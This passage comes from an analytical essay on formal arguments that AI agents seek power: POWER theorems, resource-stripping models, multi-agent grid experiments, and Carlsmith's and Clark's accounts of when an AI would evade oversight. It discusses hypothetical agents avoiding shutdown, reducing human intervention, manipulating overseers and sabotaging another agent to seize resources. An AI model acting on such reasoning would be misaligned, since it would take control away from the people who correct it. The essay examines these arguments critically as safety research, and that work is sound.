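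By March 2024 he was much more critical. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) mainly attacks a different counting argument, which holds that training will probably produce AI systems that hide their real aims, because more goals would lead a system to do this than not. He quotes a counterexample about a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sample problems. Such a problem has 19,999 possible answers, so only one in 19,999 of the functions that fit the samples also gets any particular new problem right. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost always get new problems wrong, but in practice such networks do learn to solve them.

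Turner applies the criticism to his own work too. A footnote describes him as "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites both of his papers on power-seeking. He says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving these theorems because he had accepted that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximise reward. He thinks a sound argument would have to estimate how many of a network's possible internal settings lead to each kind of behaviour, which is much harder than counting goals.

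Turner objects to predicting what training will produce by counting what it could produce. The criticisms don't affect the proofs, and in his later reply to Bensinger he still cites the retargetability theorems as showing when instrumental convergence occurs. The criticisms also don't apply to a program that computes the best policy directly from a reward function, as Harris's does. Turner excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents from his objection, and he doesn't claim that making AI safe will be easy.

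### Testing the sampling assumption

To test whether training samples goals uniformly, experimenters could train several hundred agents with the same rewards in the same environment, varying only the random numbers used to set up each network. They would then put each agent in an unfamiliar place with an off switch and n rooms, and record where it settled. If the sampling is uniform, the agents should spread evenly over rooms that are equally easy to reach. Results from CoinRun suggest that they would cluster in rooms that resemble places where they had earned rewards.

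The theorem could still hold with some clustering. It requires only that goals favouring shutdown are, taken together, no more likely than the goals obtained by swapping the shutdown reward with that of any one room. With n rooms, at most one agent in n+1 should then shut down. That limit is half the agents with one room and a tenth with nine. Experimenters could add rooms and check whether the share that shuts down stays within the limit. If 30% of the agents shut down however many rooms there were, the count would be wrong for the same reason as in Dreamland, because the extra rooms would not affect the agents' goals.

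A low share of shutdowns would be weaker evidence, since habit could also explain it. An agent that has learned to run to the right will avoid an off switch on the left whatever its goal. A more informative test would put the switch at the right-hand end, where training leads the agent, and the rooms on the left. If most agents turned back, that would support the theorem's prediction over habit. If they ran into the switch, their training record would have predicted their behaviour better than the count did.

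For a fair test, the agents must also know what the switch does. Otherwise, those that run into it may be making a mistake. But if they learn what it does by using it in training, shutdown is no longer a new state and the theorem doesn't apply. The experiment therefore needs agents that can learn about the switch another way, such as by reading a description of it.

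## When gaining options limits other agents

A robot that avoids an off switch keeps its own options open without taking anything from anyone else. A robot that learns a shorter route through a building can reach more rooms in a day without affecting what a second robot can do. A robot can also reduce another's options without gaining any itself, for example by jamming a door that only the other robot uses.

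The fifth step of the argument, in which one agent's gain limits others, therefore needs a condition that the first four steps don't supply. The condition can be scarcity, where both agents need the same thing and there isn't enough of it, as with the single master key. It can also be that one agent's options threaten another's plans, as when a caretaker can switch a robot off. The robot may then gain by removing the caretaker's options.

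### Stripping a region of its resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models an agent that gathers resources from different places. The model's universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step the agent divides its pool of resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it sends there, and the action may use them up, return them or produce more. Anything the agent doesn't allocate stays in the pool for the next step. Besides fuel or matter, a technology counts as a resource if some actions are impossible without it.

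The agent scores each region, and its only goal is to maximize the total score at the time it stops. There is no discounting, so a plan isn't penalized for being slow. The agent always finds the best plan.

Regions affect one another only through the shared pool, so an agent can be indifferent to a region, meaning that it gives every state of that region the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that whether such an agent leaves the region alone depends on whether the region offers a "cheap lunch", a plan in which every step returns at least the resources it used and some step adds new ones. An example is building solar panels, which take energy to build and later return it.

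Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region with a cheap lunch, and one of the agent's best plans leaves enough spare resources to start the cheap lunch. Then at least one of its best plans takes resources from the region. This result is weak because another plan that leaves the region alone may be just as good. But if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region. The same is true of an agent that cares about the region, if the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's total utility.

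The "Bit Universe" illustrates this with regions that are each a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it, to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. It wants as many 1s as possible, and may give some regions more weight than others. Suppose there are two regions of four bits each, all starting at 0, and the agent cares only about the second. Using that region alone, it would have to burn two bits to flip the other two, and would finish with two 1s. If it burns the four bits in the first region instead, it can finish with four.

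Suppose people live in the first region and want to keep its four 0s. They lose them whichever region the agent gives more weight. If it gives their region some weight, but less than the other, it still burns all four bits. If it gives their region more weight, it burns the other region and turns every 0 in theirs into a 1.

Thorstad objects that designers choose the weights and could easily give a high one to the region where people live, so that resources flow into it. The example shows that a high weight isn't enough, because it also has to be attached to something those people want. But Thorstad is right that the result for indifferent agents is unsurprising. It would be more worrying if agents that cared about people still took everything from them, and we can't use the model to predict how much real agents will care.

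The model is also limited as an account of competition because the people in the first region never do anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say they can include other agents only by assuming that the main agent can already predict what will happen in every region. In this model, a scanning robot that wants the same resources and might get to them first has no plans of its own.

### Two robots and one battery

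Suppose the plant robot and the scanning robot share a battery that holds 12 units of charge each day. Watering a plant or scanning a box of files takes one unit. Each day, the plant robot has 0 to 10 plants to water and the scanning robot has 0 to 10 boxes to scan. The two numbers are independent, and every value from 0 to 10 is equally likely. Neither robot's goal includes the other's work.

The plant robot charges first. If it knows how many plants need water, it takes that many units and leaves the rest. The scanning robot then runs short only if the two robots' needs add up to more than 12 units, which happens on about 30% of days (36 of the 121 possible combinations). With a battery of 20 units it would never run short, and with one of 6 units it would run short on about 74% of days.

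Now suppose the plant robot has to charge before it finds out how many plants need water. Unused charge has no downside for it, so it takes 10 units in case it needs them. The scanning robot gets the remaining two and runs short on about 73% of days. The plant robot uses only half of its charge on average. The whole increase from 30% to 73% comes from the plant robot keeping its options open.

The plant robot would do just as well taking all 12 units as taking 10, so its goal gives it no reason to leave even the last two. With a modest penalty for each unit it took, equal to the value of half a watered plant, it would take only five, because it would need a sixth on fewer than half of all days. The scanning robot would then run short on about 27% of days. The robots' goals are equally unrelated in every version, so all the differences come from the conditions under which they share the battery.

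### POWER in games

When an agent shares its environment with others, how well it can do depends on what they do. Stavrianos extended the POWER measure to cover this in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 write-up of a project that Turner supervised. A player's POWER is the highest reward it could expect by choosing its own action, given the other players' strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. The players choose at the same time, and each knows its own goal but may be unsure of the others'. Turner had first considered assuming that the other players would minimize the agent's reward, whatever its goal.

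In a *constant-sum* game, the players' rewards always add up to the same total, so one player can gain only what others lose. The main result is that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least that total. It equals the total exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

In one simple game, two robots each choose the left or the right door. The first robot gets 1 if they choose the same door, and the second gets 1 if they don't. If both always go left, the first robot already gets 1, so its POWER is 1. The second could get 1 by switching to the right, so its POWER is also 1. Their POWER adds up to 2, although their rewards always add up to 1.

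If the first robot starts choosing at random, the second can no longer do better than 1/2, whichever door it picks. The first robot's POWER is still 1, because the second always goes left. If both choose at random, each has a POWER of 1/2 and the sum falls to 1.

By this definition, a player that stops making mistakes reduces the POWER of the others, who can no longer exploit those mistakes, but doesn't gain POWER itself. Stavrianos suggests a more general principle, "power-scarcity", that one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense, increasingly so as the players become more capable.

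adamShimi, a commenter under the post, found the theorem pretty obvious, since playing better in a constant-sum game must leave the other players less able to get what they want. Turner replied that it had surprised him because he had expected the players' POWER to add up to the same total however well they played.

The theorem can't show that agents with unrelated goals will come into conflict, because agents in a constant-sum game are in complete conflict from the start. Games in which all players receive the same reward are the opposite extreme. Stavrianos suspects that every player in these games has the maximum possible POWER, but this depends on how well they coordinate. If both robots get a reward of 1 for choosing the same door, and both always go left, each has a POWER of 1. Choosing at random is also an equilibrium, and it leaves each with a POWER of 1/2.

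A follow-up post, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), places these two kinds of game at opposite ends of a scale, with POWER becoming scarcer as the players' goals agree less. Scarce resources can also bring agents with unrelated goals close to a constant-sum game. If each robot has ten jobs to do and the battery holds 12 units, they will complete 12 jobs between them however they divide the charge, as long as they waste none. With 20 units, both can finish all their jobs. Stavrianos's games last only one move, whereas Harris and Suo later measured POWER for pairs of agents that move many times on a grid.

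### Turner's conjecture about other agents

Turner and colleagues conjectured that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". In his 2022 dissertation, Turner argues informally that an agent with $1 million and two years should be able to reach many more outcomes than one with $1,000 and two months, so most goals should favour getting the money and the time. An agent with nearly all the world's resources could choose from an extremely large set of outcomes. Turner therefore speculates that optimal agents tend to seek nearly everything, which would bring them into conflict with people who want the same resources for other purposes.

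He admits that this argument is incomplete, because nobody had yet shown formally whether an agent that seeks power tends to take it from others, or when and why it would. In the experiments he cites, which were games between an agent and a human, agents that minimised the human's empowerment behaved like adversaries, and agents that maximised it were helpful. But those agents had goals about the human's empowerment, so the results can't show what happens to people when an agent wants something else.

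An agent may also prefer having more options only slightly. Suppose it can already reach 99 final states and could gain access to another 900, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For about 90% of goals, the best state is among the new ones. But on average, the highest available reward rises only from 0.99 to 0.999. An agent whose best rewards match those averages should turn down the extra states if trying for them carries a 1% risk of ending up with zero reward.

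This depends on rewards having an upper limit that the agent can nearly reach with what it already has. If a few outcomes were vastly better than the rest, each increase in options could be worth a lot. As with Tarsney's easy- and hard-to-please agents, we need to know something about the goal before we can say how much an agent would risk.

### When taking more doesn't pay

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful resources elsewhere wouldn't be enough to keep a powerful agent from taking Earth's, because it could take both. They are replying to the view, which they attribute to Tipler, that powerful machines will leave us alone because there is plenty for everyone. An agent would leave Earth alone only if Earth's resources weren't worth the effort of taking. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely, since each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight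 a day.

Their reply assumes that the agent can always use more. A robot with ten plants has no use for an eleventh unit of charge. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, an essay on how abundance affects conflict, argues that a great expansion of resources would make goals easier to reconcile, partly because some wants can be satisfied. Another reason is the growing importance of goods such as information, which one person can use without leaving less for others. But more resources can't give everyone a high rank, and they don't remove the problem of agents that want power over others.

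Trade can also make it a poor choice for an agent to take all the resources. Suppose the plant robot now wants to water as many plants as possible. It could take all 12 units of charge and water 12 plants by itself. If the scanning robot carries the water upstairs for it, each unit the plant robot keeps is enough for two plants, so it does better to keep eight units, water 16 plants and give the scanning robot the other four units in return. But if the plant robot learns to carry water just as efficiently, it no longer needs the help and can water 24 plants by taking all 12 units.

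Waser and Hall argue that intelligent machines will behave ethically because cooperation and trade are also useful for most goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an agent will trade as long as it gains more from trade than from force, but they expect this to protect people only while the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

Other agents may also fight back, and an attempt to take power may fail. Joe Carlsmith deals with these possibilities in a 2025 essay, the second in a series called *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He describes three sets of conditions that an AI must meet before it would seek power in ways its developers didn't intend:

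- *Agency*: the AI can make plans, its plans determine what it does, it sticks to them, and the plans it considers include ones for gaining power.
- *Motivation*: it cares about some outcome, over a long enough period to gain the power and then use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers but not have time.
- *Incentives*: all things considered, seeking power is better by the AI's own standards than its best alternative.

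The conditions on agency and motivation roughly match the first two steps of the argument about the robots. Carlsmith expects AI systems to meet them, or come close, because companies want AI that can carry out long, complicated projects. He is less sure about incentives, which he thinks people often leave vague, as he did in some of his earlier work. An AI may have some reason to seek power but better reasons not to.

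Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to steal about $10 million from her company, with an even chance of getting away with it. Whether she should try depends on how much she likes her present job and salary, and on how much she wants the money if she has to leave the country and live under a false identity to keep it. It also depends on how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught.

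We can put numbers on these considerations in the battery example. Suppose the plant robot can water 6 plants with a fair share of the charge and 12 if it seizes all of it. Seizing it all would require sabotaging the other robot's charger, and the plant robot dislikes doing that as much as losing 2 plants, so a successful seizure is worth 10 plants. If failure leaves it with nothing, it should try only if its chance of success is above 60%. If the caretaker responds to a failed attempt with something as bad as losing 10 plants, the chance has to be above 80%.

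Carlsmith thinks most of this comparison is unnecessary in the classic arguments about AI, which concern a hypothetical system that can take over the world very easily and in many ways. Such a system has little reason to fear failure, and if it objects to one method, it can probably find another. It then has reason to take over if it even slightly prefers the result to its best alternative. Likewise, a plant robot that was certain to succeed, and could do it without sabotage, should seize the whole battery even if it gained only one extra plant.

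Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that very rapid progress could give one AI this kind of advantage, but doesn't take it for granted. Other systems nearly as capable would probably exist by then, and people could use them to help restrain the leading one. But those systems could also join forces against people or seek power separately. He also thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on systems with perfect motives or no opportunity to do harm. Societies reduce crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither method has to work perfectly.

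### Thorstad's three claims

Thorstad's distinction between three claims can help us judge how much the formal results establish. In the battery example, Goal Realization is the claim that more charge would help many kinds of robot achieve their goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many kinds of robot would take more charge. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would take so much that the other robot could never work again.

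Arguments for an AI catastrophe need to show that agents would try to disempower humanity. Thorstad accuses Turner and colleagues of "premise shifting" because their theorems mainly support a different claim, that agents will avoid shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would matter if we already knew that an agent was trying to disempower humanity, since people might plan to stop it by turning it off. But that tendency gives us no reason to think the agent would try to disempower humanity.

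The conjecture about resources would provide such a reason if the theorems supported it. Thorstad considers two ways they might. One is that agents need as many resources as possible to keep their options open. Against this, he cites Gallow's point that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. An agent can also prefer to keep its options open without preferring to have as many options as possible.

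An agent with more POWER is better placed to achieve a range of goals, and its own goal might be to benefit humanity or save the whales. Whether seeking POWER harms others depends on what the agent wants and whether they need what it takes for itself.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares come closer to the catastrophic claim, because their agent, which they have to assume is indifferent to a region, strips it whenever the resources would let the agent do better elsewhere. Thorstad describes two ways an agent that isn't indifferent could still be dangerous. It might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value some other achievable goal enough to outweigh that harm.

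The theorem about agents that care about other agents covers both cases, because the result depends on whether the gain exceeds the concern. Suppose the plant robot cares about the scanning robot's work, but never more than it values three plants. It has no reason to seize the battery for two extra plants, but it should for six.

Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme goals in advanced systems. He asked GPT-4o, which he says was far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Turner had already answered this kind of argument in his dissertation, pointing out that a system may know what people want and still not do it. GPT-4o's reply is somewhat reassuring because it shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but the model had no opportunity to carry the plan out.

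### Human override as a cost

The scanning robot loses charge as a side effect of the plant robot's work. But when a caretaker has an off switch, the plant robot may benefit directly if the caretaker has less control over it. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that the human power to override a machine makes almost any goal harder for the machine to achieve.

Let X* be how well the agent expects to do if nobody ever intervenes, v the probability that somebody will, and L the average loss when they do. The agent then expects

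X* − vL

Suppose the plant robot would water ten plants if left alone, and six fewer on average if the caretaker steps in. With a 20% chance of intervention it expects to water 8.8 plants, and with a 5% chance it expects to water 9.7. The same would be true if the task involved boxes of files instead of plants. As long as interventions cause a loss on average, the agent does better when they are less likely.

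Clark doesn't draw goals at random, so Gallow's doubts about how to choose a distribution don't affect this result. But the result follows almost immediately from its assumptions, as Clark acknowledges, and those assumptions are demanding. The agent has to maximise expected utility. Its goal must require it to keep running for some time with the goal unchanged, which excludes any goal it could achieve by starting a process that then continues without it. The goal also can't include human welfare as an end in itself. Clark holds fixed people's ability to intervene, the resources they supply and the damage an intervention causes, so that only the likelihood of intervention varies.

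Most importantly, the agent must be "settled", which Clark uses to mean that it sees no value in interventions as a way to correct its understanding of the goal or its mistakes in pursuing it.

Even a settled agent might do nothing about what it loses through oversight. Clark considers four responses: the agent could comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, or remove them. The best response depends on what the agent would lose by each. If every way of reducing oversight would lose the agent more than it gains, the agent has what Clark calls a regret rather than an incentive.

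Clark's more original argument is about agents whose goal is human welfare. Such an agent would defeat its own purpose by destroying humanity, but it might still manipulate the few people who oversee it. Suppose 100 people oversee an agent that serves a million, and the agent adds up everyone's welfare, weighting each person equally. Even if manipulation destroyed all of the overseers' welfare, the total would fall by only 0.01%, so a slightly larger benefit to everyone else would outweigh the loss.

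Clark accepts that some theories of welfare avoid this conclusion. If living under accountable institutions is part of a good life, manipulating the overseers harms the whole million. A goal that forbids all manipulation also avoids the conclusion, because no benefit could then make up for manipulating even one person.

The result can also reverse if the agent doesn't treat its goals or competence as settled. Suppose the plant robot sometimes misreads its instructions and floods the greenhouse, and the caretaker's interventions save, on average, eight plants for every six they kill. More frequent interventions then mean more healthy plants, so a robot that knew this about itself would prefer that the caretaker keep the switch. Clark writes that it is contested how often real systems treat their goals as settled, and that no one has tested whether they treat their own competence that way.

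## Two agents with independent goals on a small grid

Turner and colleagues' conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to gather resources at the expense of others matters most if it holds for agents with unrelated goals. Stavrianos's theorem about constant-sum games doesn't cover that case. Harris and Suo studied it in 2022 using a two-agent version of POWER, which they first calculated for pairs of agents on a grid of nine cells. They call one agent H, for a human, and the other A, for a powerful AI. Both are simple programs with the same available moves, but they differ in the order in which the software computes their policies.

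### Training one agent and then the other

For a single agent, POWER averages the optimal value of a state over many goals. With two agents, the best policy for each depends on what the other does, so a state no longer has one optimal value. Assuming that both agents play optimally against each other, at a Nash equilibrium, does not always give a single value either, because a game can have several equilibria with different values, as the game of choosing the same door does. We would then have to pick an equilibrium before measuring POWER.

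Harris and Suo avoid the choice by optimising the agents one after the other:

1. Draw a pair of reward functions, one for H and one for A. Each assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every *joint state*, meaning every combination of the two agents' positions.
2. Work out H's best policy on the assumption that A picks each of its available moves with equal probability.
3. Freeze H's policy.
4. Work out A's best policy against the frozen H.
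5. For every joint state, calculate the discounted reward that each agent would collect if both followed these policies from there.
6. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average the results.

In steps 2 and 4 only one agent is choosing, while the other is simply part of its environment. Each step is therefore an ordinary Markov decision process with a definite optimal value. The averages in step 6, rescaled in the same way as for a single agent, are the two agents' POWER at joint state s:

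POWER_H(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V_H(s, γ) − R_H(s)]

POWER_A(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V_A(s, γ) − R_A(s)]

V_H and V_A are the values the two agents get when H follows its frozen policy and A follows its best reply. The main text of Harris and Suo's posts mistakenly subtracts A's reward in the first formula, though a technical appendix has the correct version. The error wouldn't change the results, because both agents' rewards average 1/2 in every state.

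The order of the steps is meant to reflect how fast people and machines learn. People learn much faster than evolution changes their surroundings, so they can treat nature as fixed. A powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that it could treat them as fixed too. In step 2, the randomly moving A represents an AI that nobody has built yet.

V_H has no asterisk because H's policy was optimal only while A moved at random. H's POWER is therefore what H gets by keeping that policy, which may be less than it could get by choosing a new one. This departs from Turner and colleagues' idea of power as an ability. A's POWER still fits that idea, since A always plays its best reply.

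Harris and Suo summarise each experiment with two correlations. They choose the reward correlation, β, which measures how far the two agents' rewards for the same joint state agree. β is 1 if the agents' reward functions are always identical and 0 if they are independent. Harris and Suo then measure the POWER correlation, α, which shows whether the joint states that are good positions for H are also good for A.

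### Results on nine cells

The two agents can share a cell, so the grid has 81 joint states. Harris and Suo compare three of them in detail: one with H in a corner, one with H in the centre and A in a corner, and one with both agents in the centre.

When the agents have identical goals, H has the most POWER when both are in the centre. Moving either agent from the centre to a side, or from a side to a corner, lowers H's POWER. A's position matters because A has more moves when it is nearer the centre, and it uses them to reach states that H also wants. A's position affects H's POWER slightly more than H's own position does. H's POWER is 0.9139 when H is in the centre and A is in a corner, and 0.9206 when they swap places. Harris and Suo explain that A can serve H's interests better than H can. A planned around H's policy, whereas H planned for a partner that moves at random.

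In this case the agents move at the same time and always receive the same reward, so every joint state must have the same value for both. It follows, without an experiment, that α is exactly 1.

With independent goals, H still has the most POWER in the centre, but it now has less there when A is also in the centre than when A is in a corner. Of the three joint states, H has the least POWER in the one where it is in a corner. A's POWER is also highest in the centre, lower at the side and lowest in a corner, but H's position has almost no effect on A's POWER. Across all 81 joint states, α is about −0.5.

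Independent goals are enough to make α negative, which Harris and Suo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default". They conclude that two agents with such goals will compete on average, and Harris describes the results as "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis".

These results are evidence for only part of the instrumental convergence thesis. In Thorstad's terms, α concerns Goal Realization, because it compares how useful positions are across many goals. It doesn't measure Goal Pursuit, because no agent in the experiment chooses a position for its POWER. A negative α means that joint states that give A many options tend to be poor ones for H, which could be true even if A never tried to reach them.

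The correlation also counts every joint state equally, including those the agents would soon leave, and it can hide conflicts in particular places. Harris and Suo give the example of two friends playing Minecraft, who may both benefit from most of what either builds. Their α could be positive over the whole game even though only one of them can mine a given block of gold.

### How much agreement brings α to zero

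Harris and Suo also tested how similar the agents' goals must be before α stops being negative. On the nine-cell grid, α was negative until the correlation between the agents' rewards reached about 0.2, then rose smoothly to 1 as the correlation increased.

To get a reward correlation between 0 and 1, they mixed the two cases already described. With probability β they gave the agents identical reward functions, and otherwise they drew the functions independently. Each state's POWER is then a weighted average of its POWER in the two cases:

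POWER at β = β × (POWER with identical goals) + (1−β) × (POWER with independent goals)

At β = 0.2, two in every ten pairs agree about everything, the other eight have unrelated goals, and none agree only partly. The 0.2 is therefore the probability of getting an AI with the same goals rather than unrelated ones, and one can infer little from it about an AI that shares some of a person's goals. Harris and Suo note that the shape of the curve depends strongly on how they mixed the two cases, and that they could have mixed them in many other ways.

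They also warn against using correlation outside toy examples to measure how well two goals agree. Suppose there are 100 possible states and H's rewards for them are the numbers from 1 to 100. A's rewards are the same, except that H's best state is A's worst and H's worst is A's best. The correlation between the two sets of rewards is still about 0.88. But if A is far-sighted and can hold the pair in any state, it will choose the worst one for H.

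### Rewards that depend on both positions

It is odd that α is ever negative on this grid, since nothing runs out and the agents can pass through each other, so neither can block a route. (Harris and Suo stopped the agents from sharing a cell in a later experiment on a maze.) α can be negative because the first step of the procedure assigns each reward to a joint state.

As Harris and Suo note, this means that when A moves, H faces a completely different set of rewards for the cells it can move to. For example, the plant robot might value being in the lobby at 0.9 when the scanning robot is in the basement and at 0.1 when it is on the stairs. These values are arbitrary, and the scanning robot's values are just as arbitrary and depend just as much on where the plant robot is. We can't infer anything about one robot's values from the other's, so their goals are statistically independent. Yet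 each robot's reward depends as much on the other's position as on its own.

Harris and Suo don't report what happens without this feature, but we can work it out. Let H's reward depend only on H's cell and A's reward only on A's cell, and leave everything else as it was. Since the agents can't get in each other's way, A's position has no effect on where H can go or on what H earns there. H's best policy is the one it would follow alone on the grid, and its value depends only on where it starts. The same is true of A. So for some functions g and f,

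POWER_H(h, a) = g(h) and POWER_A(h, a) = f(a)

where h is H's cell and a is A's cell. Write ḡ and f̄ for the averages of these functions over the nine cells. The correlation α has the same sign as the covariance,

1/81 × sum over all h and a of [g(h) − ḡ] × [f(a) − f̄]

The 81 joint states pair every h with every a exactly once, so the double sum is the sum of g(h) − ḡ over all h multiplied by the sum of f(a) − f̄ over all a. Both sums are zero because deviations from an average cancel. So α = 0 at every discount factor for which positions differ in POWER.

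This argument holds even if the goals are not independent. If both agents give the same reward to the same cell, H's POWER still depends only on h and A's only on a, so α is still zero. The result that identical goals give α = 1 also relies on joint rewards, which give both agents the same reward for the same arrangement of the pair.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Joint rewards allow A's position to matter to H, but they don't alone explain why H should do worse when A has more options. The reason is easiest to see when both agents care only about the next step. Harris and Suo don't calculate this case, but it reproduces their main findings.

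Suppose H is in the centre, where it has five moves including staying put, and A is in a corner, where it has three. There are 15 possible next joint states, three for each of H's moves. H expects A to move at random, so it chooses the move whose three states have the highest average reward for H. A's move then determines which of those three rewards H receives. A chooses based on its own rewards, which are unrelated to H's, so the outcome is effectively random for H. On average, H receives the highest of five averages, each taken over three random numbers, which is about 0.69.

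If A is in the centre instead, each group has five rewards. An average of five random numbers tends to be closer to 1/2 than an average of three, so the best of the five groups tends to have a lower average, and H gets about 0.65.

A has an easier problem because it knows H's policy. It can therefore predict which group H will choose and pick the joint state in that group with the highest reward for itself. On average, this gives A the same POWER as a short-sighted agent alone on the grid, wherever H is.

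| | A in a corner | A at a side | A in the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| H's POWER, H in a corner | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| H's POWER, H at a side | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| H's POWER, H in the centre | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| A's POWER, wherever H is | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Harris and Suo compare three joint states, and the calculation ranks them in the same order as their experiment. Over all 81 joint states, it gives an α of about −0.6, close to the −0.5 they report. The sizes also look right. In their later maze, with γ = 0.1 and no blocking, H's POWER fell from 0.680 to 0.653 when A stood at a junction rather than in a corridor. For an H with four moves, the calculation gives 0.67 when A has three moves and 0.65 when A has four.

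A is nearly indifferent to H's position, which Harris and Suo attribute to A's ability to exploit H's fixed policy almost perfectly. In the one-step case A is completely indifferent, because a predictable partner doesn't limit A's choice among its own moves.

H is hurt because it can't tell where A will go, and there are more possibilities when A has more moves. A's optimisation doesn't hurt H here, since H's figures in the table would be exactly the same if A had kept moving at random. So at this horizon it would be misleading to describe the negative correlation as a struggle in which A wins what H loses.

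The agents' goals conflict more over longer horizons. A can steer the pair over many steps towards a joint state with a high reward for itself, relying on H to keep following its frozen policy. The pair can be in only one joint state at a time, and the best one for A is unlikely to be the best one for H. In that respect, the joint state is like the single master key in the office building. But no equally simple formula covers this case, and we can't tell from α alone how much of the effect comes from A's steering and how much from H's failure to foresee A's moves.

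### What counts as an independent goal

Whether joint rewards are a reasonable assumption depends on what H and A represent. The plant robot's reward doesn't normally depend on whether the scanning robot is in the basement or on the stairs. A model in which it depends heavily on this, in a different way for every pair of rooms, exaggerates how closely ordinary tasks are related. "Independent goals" probably brings to mind robots like these. Separate rewards fit them better, and that version of the model predicts no misalignment until the robots need the same thing or get in each other's way.

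A good argument on the other side is that people care about more than their own location. They care about the state of forests, cities and the climate, and a powerful AI could change all of these while working on something else. A goal about the whole state of the world also covers what other agents do to it. Gallow's Sia has desires of this sort. If H represents humanity and A represents a machine able to rearrange most of what humanity cares about, H should have a stake in what A does.

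That argument requires only that H's rewards depend on A's position. Suppose H's rewards depend on both positions, as before, but A's depend only on A's own cell. The one-step calculation doesn't change, because A still takes the highest of three, four or five random rewards and H still can't foresee which move that will be, so α is still about −0.6. If instead only A's rewards depend on the other agent's position, H's POWER depends on its own cell alone and α is zero. The negative correlation in the short-sighted case therefore comes entirely from the effect of A's position on H's rewards. This fits the usual worry about AI quite well, since what Bostrom's pi-calculating machine does with the planet matters greatly to people even though the machine has no interest in them.

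The assumption that these stakes have no pattern is harder to defend. On the grid, H's reward when A is in one cell is independent of its reward when A is in the next, so every step A takes gives H an unrelated set of rewards. Readers of Gallow's draft objected to the same assumption about Sia's desires. Most of what real agents do makes little difference to most other people, and similar actions usually have similar effects. If H's reward depended mainly on its own cell and only slightly on A's, A's position would explain less of the variation in H's POWER and α would be closer to zero. If we treat A's POWER as depending only on its own cell, A's position must explain at least a quarter of that variation on the nine-cell grid, because the square of −0.5 is 0.25.

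An experiment could test this by giving H a reward that is part own-cell and part joint, and gradually increasing the joint part. The joint share at which the agents' instrumental interests start to diverge would be more informative than α at β = 0, because it would show how strong a stake one agent needs in the other's behaviour for this to happen. Harris and Suo also propose experiments that change the distribution of rewards. They point out that real-world rewards are sparser than theirs and often follow power laws, in which a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest.

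### An H that never adapts

H's ignorance of A contributes as much to the result as the joint rewards do. In the one-step case, if H knew in advance how A would reply to each of its moves, each move would lead to one known joint state instead of a group of possible ones, and H could choose the best. Its POWER would be the same as if it were alone on the grid, wherever A was. A would still get the highest of its own available rewards. H's POWER would then depend only on h and A's only on a, so α would be zero even with fully joint rewards.

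A short-sighted H could therefore remove the misalignment just by learning what A does. This wouldn't be enough in general for far-sighted agents, since they might want the pair to settle in different joint states. The difference matters for interpreting α, because an H that wants an incompatible outcome needs a partner with different goals or some way of stopping A, rather than just better information about A's moves.

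Harris defends the frozen H as describing the extreme case, in which machines learn so fast that people can't respond at all. He accepts that it isn't a good model of a transition in which the two sides learn at more similar speeds. It also can't represent two chess players of roughly equal strength, for whom a good position is valuable largely because it lets them reply to whatever the opponent does.

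A knows everything relevant about H's policy, and H doesn't consider A's existence during its own training. One reader asked about two agents that want exactly the same house built but can't observe each other's reasoning. Each might conclude that the house could go wrong without its own supervision, and start protecting itself and gathering resources, until the two were fighting over a project they agreed about. Harris replied that the model is of little use for such cases. The result that α = 1 for identical goals is therefore no reassurance about agents that have good reason to doubt each other.

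Harris and Suo mention that in early tests, the results also depended fairly strongly on A's starting policy, which H trains against. When A started with a fixed rule instead of moving at random, H usually coped less well with the optimised A. They don't show these data, but the one-step calculation suggests why.

If H trains against an A that never moves, H chooses its move for the single joint state that would result if A stayed put. Once A follows its own rewards, it stays put only one time in three from a corner and one time in five from the centre. The rest of the time, H receives an ordinary random reward, averaging 1/2. With H in the centre, its POWER falls from 0.69 to about 0.61 when A is in a corner, and from 0.65 to about 0.57 when A is in the centre. Training against a random partner at least makes H choose moves that work reasonably well whatever A does.

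*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes a measure of human power that covers a wide variety of possible human goals, as POWER does, but tries to describe people more realistically by allowing for social norms and limited rationality. Harris and Suo measure what happens to H's POWER when A pursues something else, whereas the 2025 paper suggests making human power the AI's objective, and cautiously concludes that this might be safer than giving the AI a direct utility function. The AI would pursue that objective "softly", without pushing it to the maximum. Because such an AI's terminal goal would depend on people's options, the results for independent goals wouldn't apply to it.

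### The POWERplay toolkit

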